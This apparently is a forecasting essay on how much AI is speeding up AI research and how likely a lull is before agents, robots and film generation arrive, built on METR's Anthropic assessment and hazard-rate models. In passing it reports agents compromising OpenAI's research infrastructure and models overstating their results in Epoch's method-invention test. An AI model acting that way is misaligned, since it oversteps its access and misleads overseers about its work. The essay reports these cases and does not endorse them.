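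Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that gives labor and experimental compute equal weight. The pace at which researchers improve algorithms depends on the square root of the product of the two. Overall progress combines better algorithms with larger training runs. The table applies this model to the Amdahl example and assumes that algorithms and training compute each normally contribute half of progress.

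| What speeds up | By how much |
|---|---|
| The 80% of research tasks that AI helps with | 10 times |
| All research work | 3.6 times |
| Improvement in algorithms, with no extra compute for experiments | 1.9 times |
| Overall progress, with training compute growing as before | 1.4 times |

Linch (2026) similarly argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the Manhattan Project's physicists would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

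Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress and works back to the labor speed-up it would require. Algorithms would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in labor once she allows for some uncertainty. Ideas also get harder to find, so after several months of fast progress the figure is probably nearer ten. This means each researcher working ten times as fast, which is much better than having ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites another forecasting model in which the required speed-up is about eightfold.

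A one-time speed-up in research labor raises the pace of progress only temporarily. Suppose AI made every researcher ten times faster overnight and then stopped improving. In Cotra's model, research input would jump by √10, or 3.2-fold. At OpenAI's past growth rates, fourfold a year for compute and 1.6-fold for staff, input grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the jump equals about 15 months of ordinary growth. Algorithms would improve very quickly at first, but as further improvements got harder to find, the pace would drift back to the old rate, leaving algorithms about 15 months ahead of where they would have been.

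### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has already sped up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

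Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

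Outsiders cannot check that 80%, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR adds that much of this evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", even for people who saw it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

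Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

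The acceleration looks smaller outside Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The record on Epoch's public index rose by about 16 points in the eleven months to November 2026, after allowing for the index's revision. That annual rate of about 17 points is 1.2 to 1.4 times the earlier pace, depending on whether the comparison is with the trend since 2024 or with 2025 alone. Mowshowitz replies that companies keep their strongest models to themselves and that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes them.

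### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Progress at Anthropic sped up before the company credited AI for it. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, records a speed-up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where one placed the bend in the trend. Anthropic attributed the speed-up to advances by human researchers. It also looked into early reports of large contributions by AI and found that they did not hold up.

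METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, possibly including reinforcement learning. If Anthropic got the full benefit of reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist's reading of the index suggests, its progress would have doubled at about that time without AI helping with the research. For METR's 80% to be right, AI must have replaced those other factors as the main cause within months. That is possible, because Anthropic cited a productivity gain of about fourfold in April, and staff informally reported about twelvefold by November. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, and Redwood Research thought the April survey mostly captured impressions.

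Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. If AI made researchers much faster, the company would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and some of the extra progress would come from the chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in algorithms is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A rough calculation shows why. If labor and compute both rose by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

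This dispute matters for a lull because, if nearly half of the acceleration came from extra experiments, a chip shortage would remove that half just when AI doing research was supposed to make up for the shortage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI. Regular figures on both would do much to settle the dispute.

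### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

At Google DeepMind, by contrast, AI wrote most of the production code in October 2026, yet the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

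Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if the effect began with the models after Argon, but it would then have gone from insignificant to major in less than two months. The October statement deserves more weight for now because it came with measurements, while the November one was an executive's judgment.

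OpenAI reports that before June 2026 its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labor. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, and researchers asked for less technical help. Attendance at several teams' office hours fell, and one team stopped holding them so it could concentrate on other improvements. OpenAI believes these changes are speeding up research, but warns that progress probably won't keep pace with these measures of activity. Its compute had also grown, so researchers would have run more experiments anyway. Agents succeeded more often at the tasks staff gave them, but more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

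### Why more code need not mean faster progress

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Code is an input to research, and when it is easier to produce, people tend to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before.

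METR separates the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the increase in value. Suppose a researcher used to draw one chart per experiment because it took an hour. With AI a chart takes six minutes, so the researcher draws ten. AI saves 54 minutes on the original chart and appears to save nine hours on all ten, which would have taken ten hours by hand. But if the other nine charts show nothing useful, value doesn't increase, because the researcher still spends an hour to get one useful chart.

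Likewise, a lab could run more experiments every month without finding good methods any faster. Researchers try their most promising ideas first, so later ones are worth less on average. With a fixed supply of chips, running ten times as many experiments also leaves each with a tenth of the compute, and Davidson notes that some improvements may appear only at large scale.

A large speedup on one task can also be a misleading measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. By Amdahl's law, the overall benefit depends on how much of Anthropic's research is this kind of work.

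Controlled trials, which should settle the question, have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. When it repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some of the work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the tools' benefit.

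METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which every participant had AI. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between models released four months apart, but the task suited AI well because it had a single number to improve and gave quick feedback.

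Inventing a method is a much harder test. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

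Fable 5 helped a lot with speeding up a script but was almost no help in inventing a training method. Each result comes from a single task, but both fit METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. If ending a lull takes new ideas, AI was still weakest at the work that would matter most.

### How far the speed-up reaches agents, robots and video

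Nobody has published how much of the work on each capability AI could speed up, so the shares in this table are guesses, included to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Capability | Share of development that AI makes ten times faster | Overall speed-up | Limit if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon agents | 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| Full video generation | 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
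| General robot control | 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

Software agents should benefit most from AI-run research, because the agents doing the research are also the product being improved. A computer can also check thousands of short coding tasks in minutes. But the advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. An attempt at a week-long task can take a model about three days, and even a faster researcher has to wait for the result.

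Robots have to work in real time. A company needs roughly 4,700 attempts with each version of a robot to tell a 99% success rate at a chore from a 99.5% success rate. If an attempt takes five minutes, ten robots working 20 hours a day need almost four days for one such comparison, and someone has to reset the chore between attempts, for example by unfolding towels. More robots would shorten the test, but they cost money and break down.

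In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of progress robotics and other physical fields would make in a calendar year if AI did all their intellectual work. For robots, the answer depends heavily on simulation. If the AIs built simulators that modeled friction and contact accurately, much of the testing could be done on computers, and the 30% in the table would be far too low. Robots also improve indirectly whenever their underlying language model does.

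Video is somewhere in between. Programs can measure flicker or a changing face, but how good a story is depends partly on taste. People preferred MAGI-2's clips to its preview's 71% of the time. Confirming a preference that strong takes about 40 comparisons, which means 40 minutes of viewing for 30-second clips but 120 hours for 90-minute films. An AI critic could make most of these comparisons if its judgments matched the audience's.

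Faster research on agents could slow robot control and video generation, because all three compete for chips. OpenAI gave up Sora when computing power was scarce and could earn more if used for coding agents. If AI systems that do research make each experiment on agents more valuable, a company with a fixed supply of chips has less reason to use them for video.

### Preventing a lull, or hiding one

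AI systems doing research would prevent a compute-driven lull only if their contribution grew fast enough every year. The table extends Cotra's model to show how fast total research labor, human and AI, must grow to keep overall progress at the same pace. As before, the model assumes that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year while compute grows fourfold and staff 1.6-fold.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in research labor needed |
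|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2-fold | 9-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 18-fold |
| none | 50-fold |

AI looks able to offset a mild slowdown in compute growth at first, but offsetting a long one would require AI that does practically all of the research. If the growth of compute halved to twofold a year, research labor would have to grow ninefold a year to compensate. Taken at face value, Anthropic's figures rose about that fast, from fourfold in April to twelvefold in November, but the rise would have to continue. With staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, AI's contribution would have to reach about 67-fold in one year and about 375-fold in two. By Amdahl's law, it can't exceed 100-fold while people do even 1% of the work at their old speed.

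OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about when Whitfill and colleagues expected the company's compute growth to start slowing. If OpenAI succeeds on time, the slowdown might never show in the scores. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the speedup doesn't reinforce itself, and is unsure whether it will.

Partial automation is more likely to hide the slowdown for a while than to prevent it. A one-off boost worth 15 months of research could keep scores on trend for a year or more while growth in chips and money fell. Forecasters would see scores still on trend and conclude that compute mattered less than they had thought. Once the boost ran out, progress would slow with little warning, a year or two after its cause began.

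AI might, however, shorten a lull caused by a missing idea. Alexander's version of Lindy's Law gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years. If research ran twice as fast, those three years would include six years' worth of research, and the chance would rise to 40%. Epoch's October test is a reason to expect a smaller increase until models get better at inventing methods.

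AIs that do research can't prevent a slowdown that people choose, and they may make one more likely. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower improvement while METR was still studying the company. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restricted its Astra model further in August, and most of the chips this freed went to training and experiments on other models. A longer pause limited to the most capable agents might likewise free chips for video and robots.

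## Indicators to watch and how to turn them into a probability

A stall in progress and each of the three capabilities could come at any time, and the question is whether the stall comes first. Ord used hazard rates to describe agents' mistakes, and they can also describe the chance per year of each of these events.

Suppose a lull has a rate of λ and a capability has a rate of μ, and both rates are constant and independent. In any short interval, the chance of a lull is proportional to λ and the chance of the capability arriving is proportional to μ. The chance that the lull comes first is therefore

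*P* = λ / (λ + μ).

The rates here are illustrations, not estimates. A lull rate of 0.15 a year gives about a 14% chance that a lull starts in a given year, and an arrival rate of 0.35 a year for each capability gives about a 50% chance that a given capability arrives within two years.

| Question | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lull before the first of the three capabilities | 0.15 / (0.15 + 1.05) | 12.5% |
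| Lull before a given capability, such as robot control | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35) | 30% |
| Lull before all three have arrived | 1 − (1.05/1.20) × (0.70/0.85) × (0.35/0.50) | about 50% |

The last row multiplies three chances: that the first capability arrives before any lull, that the second then does, and that the third then does too. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of a lull before all three have arrived. Jay's guess covers that same period, so this row fits it best.

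The slowest capability affects the probability most. If agents had a rate of 0.7, video 0.35 and robots 0.1, the chance of a lull before all three have arrived would rise to 66%. The chance of a lull before robots alone would be 60%, so faster progress on agents and video would hardly lower the 66%.

### Why the rates move together

In reality, the rates are not independent. A slow stretch counts as a lull only after several months, and during those months it also delays the capabilities. At a rate of 0.35 a year, a capability has a 16% chance of arriving within six months. If the slow stretch halves that rate, the chance falls to 8%, which makes it more likely that the lull comes first.

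Shared causes matter more. A shortage of chips or money makes a lull more likely and also slows progress on agents, robots and video. Suppose money is equally likely to be plentiful or scarce. When it is plentiful, the lull rate is 0.05 and each capability's rate is 0.5. When it is scarce, the lull rate is 0.25 and each capability's rate is 0.2. The average rates are still 0.15 for a lull and 0.35 for each capability.

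| | Easy money | Tight money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lull before the first capability | 3% | 29% | 16% |
| Lull before a given capability | 9% | 56% | 32% |
| Lull before all three | 16% | 81% | 48% |

The averages are close to the simple calculation, but the two situations are very different. A forecaster would learn far more from knowing which one applies than from refining the average rates. Indicators are useful mainly for telling the two situations apart.

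The rates may also change over time. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes 2028 to 2032 as a make-or-break period, when spare chips, electricity and technical staff may run out. Suppose the lull rate is 0.05 for the next year and 0.25 after that, rather than a constant 0.15. The chance that a lull comes first then falls from 13% to 10% for a capability with a rate of 1 a year, and rises from 60% to 66% for one with a rate of 0.1. A shortage late in the decade would therefore mostly affect capabilities still missing by then, most likely general robot control.

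### How often lulls have happened

AI has had two long slumps, usually called the AI winters. The first began in the mid-1970s, after the British government's Lighthill report criticized the field and both Britain and the United States cut funding. The second began around 1987, when the market for specialized AI computers collapsed and companies found that expert systems cost too much to maintain. Funding and confidence fell both times, but nobody had an index to measure how much the technology itself slowed.

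AI has had two slumps in the 70 years since the field began, or about 0.03 a year. With so few cases, the true rate could be anything from one slump in ten years to one in nearly 300. In 2026 the AI industry also has customers paying tens of billions of dollars a year, which it lacked in 1974 and 1987, so the old rate may not apply at all.

The best recent candidate for a lull is the period after GPT-4, but whether it counts as one depends on whether we start counting just before GPT-4's release or just after it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and scored about 126 on Epoch's index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of June 2024, scored 130, a gain of 4 points in 15 months when the trend at the time would have given 10. But GPT-4 had itself scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. Counting from that launch, the gain was 11 points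 in 19 months, or about 7 a year, close to the trend of 8.

Wiblin's account of how companies keep progress going suggests another estimate. They moved from pretraining to training on human feedback, then to reasoning and longer thinking, and pretraining recovered in 2026, making three changes of method without a long gap. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a risk from a short record, adds one failure and one success to the count, which gives a 20% chance that the next change fails to come in time. At one change every 1.5 to 2 years, the lull rate is 0.10 to 0.13 a year. The rule treats the changes as similar and independent, which is generous, but it at least uses evidence from the present industry.

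The next table keeps each capability's rate at 0.35 and varies only what counts as a lull.

| Definition of a lull | Past cases | Rate per year | Chance before a given capability | Chance before all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slump of several years, like an AI winter | 2 in 70 years | 0.03 | 8% | 14% |
| A measured slowdown of six months or more | None clear in 5 years | 0.1 | 22% | 38% |
| The same, counting the gap after GPT-4 | 1 in 5 years | 0.2 | 36% | 58% |
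| A period that many observers felt was slow | 2 in under 4 years | 0.5 | 59% | 84% |

The second row counts half a case, a common convention that avoids treating an event as impossible just because it has not happened yet. Five years without a lull would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.6. The last row counts the complaints of late 2024 and those of mid-2025. Two people could agree on everything about AI and still give answers as far apart as 14% and 84%, because one counts only an AI winter as a stall and the other also counts a period of complaints.

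### Which indicators to watch

The technology writer Steve Newman drew up a list of signs in early 2025, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He wanted to tell a fast path to AGI from a slow one, but most of his signs would also weaken in a lull. They include:

- capital spending on data centers that keeps growing geometrically
- people giving AI longer and longer tasks in real work, and finding the wait and the cost worthwhile
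- progress on tasks that have no clear right answer
- adoption by people who don't rearrange their work to suit the AI
- at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models

The first two are easy to follow. The last is a poor warning sign, because people usually recognize a breakthrough only after others have built on it. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would see the answer. METR's report on Anthropic has since shown them part of it, though much of the evidence was removed.

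His slow scenario includes a possible lull, in which investors pull back temporarily because a slower pace looks more cost-effective. AI only doubles the speed at which people search for new ideas. Agents stay unreliable, and commentators are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well after 2030. By the end of 2026, agents had already progressed beyond what this scenario describes, at least in software.

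The table separates leading indicators, which should change before AI progress does, from direct ones, which measure progress itself. The thresholds are rough judgments based on recent rates of change.

| Indicator | Source and frequency | Reading that would suggest a lull | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading** | | | |
| Spending plans | Cloud companies' results, every quarter | Planned spending falls two quarters in a row | Payments move between quarters, or chips get cheaper |
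| Chip deliveries | Epoch AI's estimates, by quarter | Computing power sold grows less than 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in 2026 | Buyers wait for the next generation of chips |
| Hours of robot data | Announcements by Figure, Generalist and others, irregular | Collection stops growing for a year | Companies go quiet, or switch to fewer but more useful recordings |
| **Direct** | | | |
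| Epoch's capabilities index | Epoch AI, after major releases | Best score more than 3 points below trend for six months | A long gap between releases, or a revision of old scores |
| Time horizon at 80% success | METR, as it tests new models | No doubling in nine months | A new set of tasks, or too few long ones |
| Unassisted success in real work | OpenAI, irregular | No rise in six months on tasks of four to eight hours | Staff give agents harder work |
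| Robot success in unfamiliar homes | Figure, one trial so far | No rise after a year on the same chores | Harder homes, or a stricter rule for success |
| Minutes of coherent video without human editing | Product launches and user tests, irregular | No longer videos and no fewer rejected clips for a year | Developers compete on price, or leave the market |
| Price of a fixed result, such as a minute of 1080p video | Price lists, at any time | No fall for a year, with no gain in quality | A chip shortage raises prices while models improve |

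Spending plans give the earliest warning of a stall, but they can be falsely reassuring. The State of AI Report's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* acknowledges wrongly predicting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, because there was little evidence that customers could use them. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, but the doubts about customers remained. Robot funding could therefore stay high for years while robots barely improved.

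The direct indicators for robots and video are the weakest in the table because no independent body repeats the same home trial or film request with each new model. If an independent group tested robots on the same three chores in thirty rented homes every six months, the results would be more useful than all the current announcements about robot data.

Watching many indicators also produces false alarms. If each of the nine had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 37%, but the chance of two or more would be only 7%. It makes sense to wait for two that don't share a cause. Falling chip deliveries add little evidence when spending plans are already falling, because companies that plan to spend less will order fewer chips. A flat time horizon at 80% success would add much more evidence.

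A forecaster can then update the earlier estimate. Suppose easy and tight money seem equally likely, and spending plans fall for two consecutive quarters. If such falls are three times as likely when money is tight, the odds of tight money become 3 to 1, and the chance of a lull before a given capability arrives rises from 32% to 44%. A second, independent warning of the same strength raises it to 51%. If the first indicator had instead favored easy money equally strongly, the chance would have fallen to 21%. No single reading should turn confidence in progress into confidence in a lull.

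### How forecasters have erred

In January, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. She reasoned that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, and added a few hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

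She withdrew the forecast on 5 March, less than two months later, and guessed more than 100 hours instead. By September the best horizon was already at the top of her original range.

Most of the error came from the choice of trend. In eleven and a half months, five hours grows to about 16 if it doubles every seven months, and to about 37 if it doubles every four. Cotra's forecast was much closer to the slower trend. She did better on Epoch's index, for which she predicted 169 by the end of the year in the same set of forecasts. The record in November was 174, or perhaps 171 on the older version of the scale.

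Her revision also shows how people can start to perceive a lull. Someone who had adopted the March guess might call an 80-hour horizon at the end of December a slowdown, even though the horizon would have grown 16-fold in a year.

Cotra has erred in the other direction too. For 2025 she overestimated models' scores on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated companies' revenue. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in August 2026, she scored ten of her forecasts for that year and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. The gains were uneven. A model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play, but no agent was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She adds that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

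Larger groups have made bigger forecasting errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. The median expert also expected agents to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. On METR's tasks, agents were already close to that level by the end of 2026.

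*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same 339-member panel gave a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, ten months later. One early success doesn't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but together with the time horizons it suggests that the panel has underestimated progress on work that a computer can check. It is weak evidence about robots or film, where progress hasn't yet surprised anyone in the same way.

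Forecasts can also change while measured progress stays on trend. According to Wiblin, users of the forecasting site Metaculus began 2025 expecting strong AGI in July 2031, but later moved their date to November 2033. The best models finished 2025 on trend. The causes Wiblin gives include that skill at mathematics and programming had not carried over to jobs such as booking a flight, and that analysts came to think companies lacked the chips to keep scaling up thinking time and reinforcement learning as they had before. These were reasons to expect slower progress, not evidence that it had already slowed. A later forecast date is therefore better evidence that people perceive a slowdown than that one has been measured.

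### Current forecasts for agents

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August the AI Futures Project added a simple method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

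months to wait = *D* · log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Here *u* is the present uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimates *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and *D* at five months, which gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The result is sensitive to the present uplift, which nobody has measured well. If it were 1.2 instead of 2, the wait would be 33 months, until spring 2029.

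Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. The project also judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for every method and acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

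These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible and that governments don't slow them down. They therefore leave out government action, the one cause of a lull that could stop large training runs within months.

### Current forecasts for robots and video

Expectations for household robots fell during 2025. Bettors on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, put the chance of robots that do chores very reliably before 2030 at 67% in January 2025 and 49% in December (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*). Both estimates predate Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes.

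Metaculus forecasters were more hopeful about an easier question. In July 2026, 112 of them gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030. This question is easier because some humanoids already cost less than that, and a robot can learn a task from video without doing it reliably. Forecasters on the site expected precise work to take longer. Their central estimate for robots that can build a personal computer on their own was August 2030, although only 19 people had answered.

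Survey questions can also assume optimistic progress in robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to choose between scenarios for 2030, and in the slowest one household robots can already make a cup of coffee. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* argues that this "slow" scenario describes fast progress. Anyone who expected less had no suitable option, so even if many experts chose the slow scenario, that would not mean they expect such robots by 2030.

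For film, a Manifold market gave a 26% chance on 18 April 2026 that AI will be able to turn a single prompt into a complete, well-made feature by early 2028, down from 38% in May 2025. OpenAI had announced the end of Sora a few weeks before the April reading, and several traders gave that as a reason to sell. FutureSearch's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full* (2026) also called such a film very unlikely, noting that the 95-minute AI film *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets* had needed thousands of manual generations and heavy editing. Both forecasts are about something comparable to a big-budget studio film, so a coherent 90-minute film of any quality should have a higher chance.

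One hobbyist's attempt in July 2026 gives a better idea of how much progress is still needed. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, a LessWrong post, describes a 108-minute adaptation of a horror novel, for which Claude Fable 5 coordinated eleven other models. The final cut used only 13% of the footage. At ten cents a second, generating just the footage in the final cut would cost $645, but generating all of it would cost $5,146.

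The post's author called the film a failure. Claude could supervise hours of video generation without help, but its first storyboard was only 49 minutes long. It also lost track of corrections. The author sent about 400 lines of comments after each viewing, and some errors were still there several versions later. The author expects developers to fix these problems by the end of 2027. The share of usable footage and the number of repeated corrections would be better indicators than a film's length, because they measure how much human work remains.

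### From forecasts to rates

If forecasters give a probability *p* that something will arrive within *t* years, the matching constant rate is

μ = −ln(1 − *p*) / *t*.

Manifold's 49% chance of a household robot within four years implies a hazard rate of 0.17 a year, and its 26% chance of a film within 1.7 years implies 0.18. OpenAI's internal figures pointed to agents doing a full day's work at 80% success in autumn 2028. Assuming an even chance that this happens by then gives a rate of about 0.37 a year.

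With those rates, the chance of a lull before all three capabilities arrive is 22% for a slump like an AI winter, 53% for a measured slowdown of six months or more, and 92% for a period that many people feel is slow. Each chance is higher than in the earlier table because robots and film arrive later under the forecasts than under the illustrative rate of 0.35.

These estimates of the chance of a lull are probably somewhat too high. The film market sets a stricter standard than a coherent 90 minutes, so its rate is too low. Traders who fear a lull also factor it into their prices, but the calculation needs the rate at which a capability would arrive if no lull came first. If the true rates for robots and film were twice as high, the chance of a measured lull before all three capabilities would fall from 53% to about 37%.
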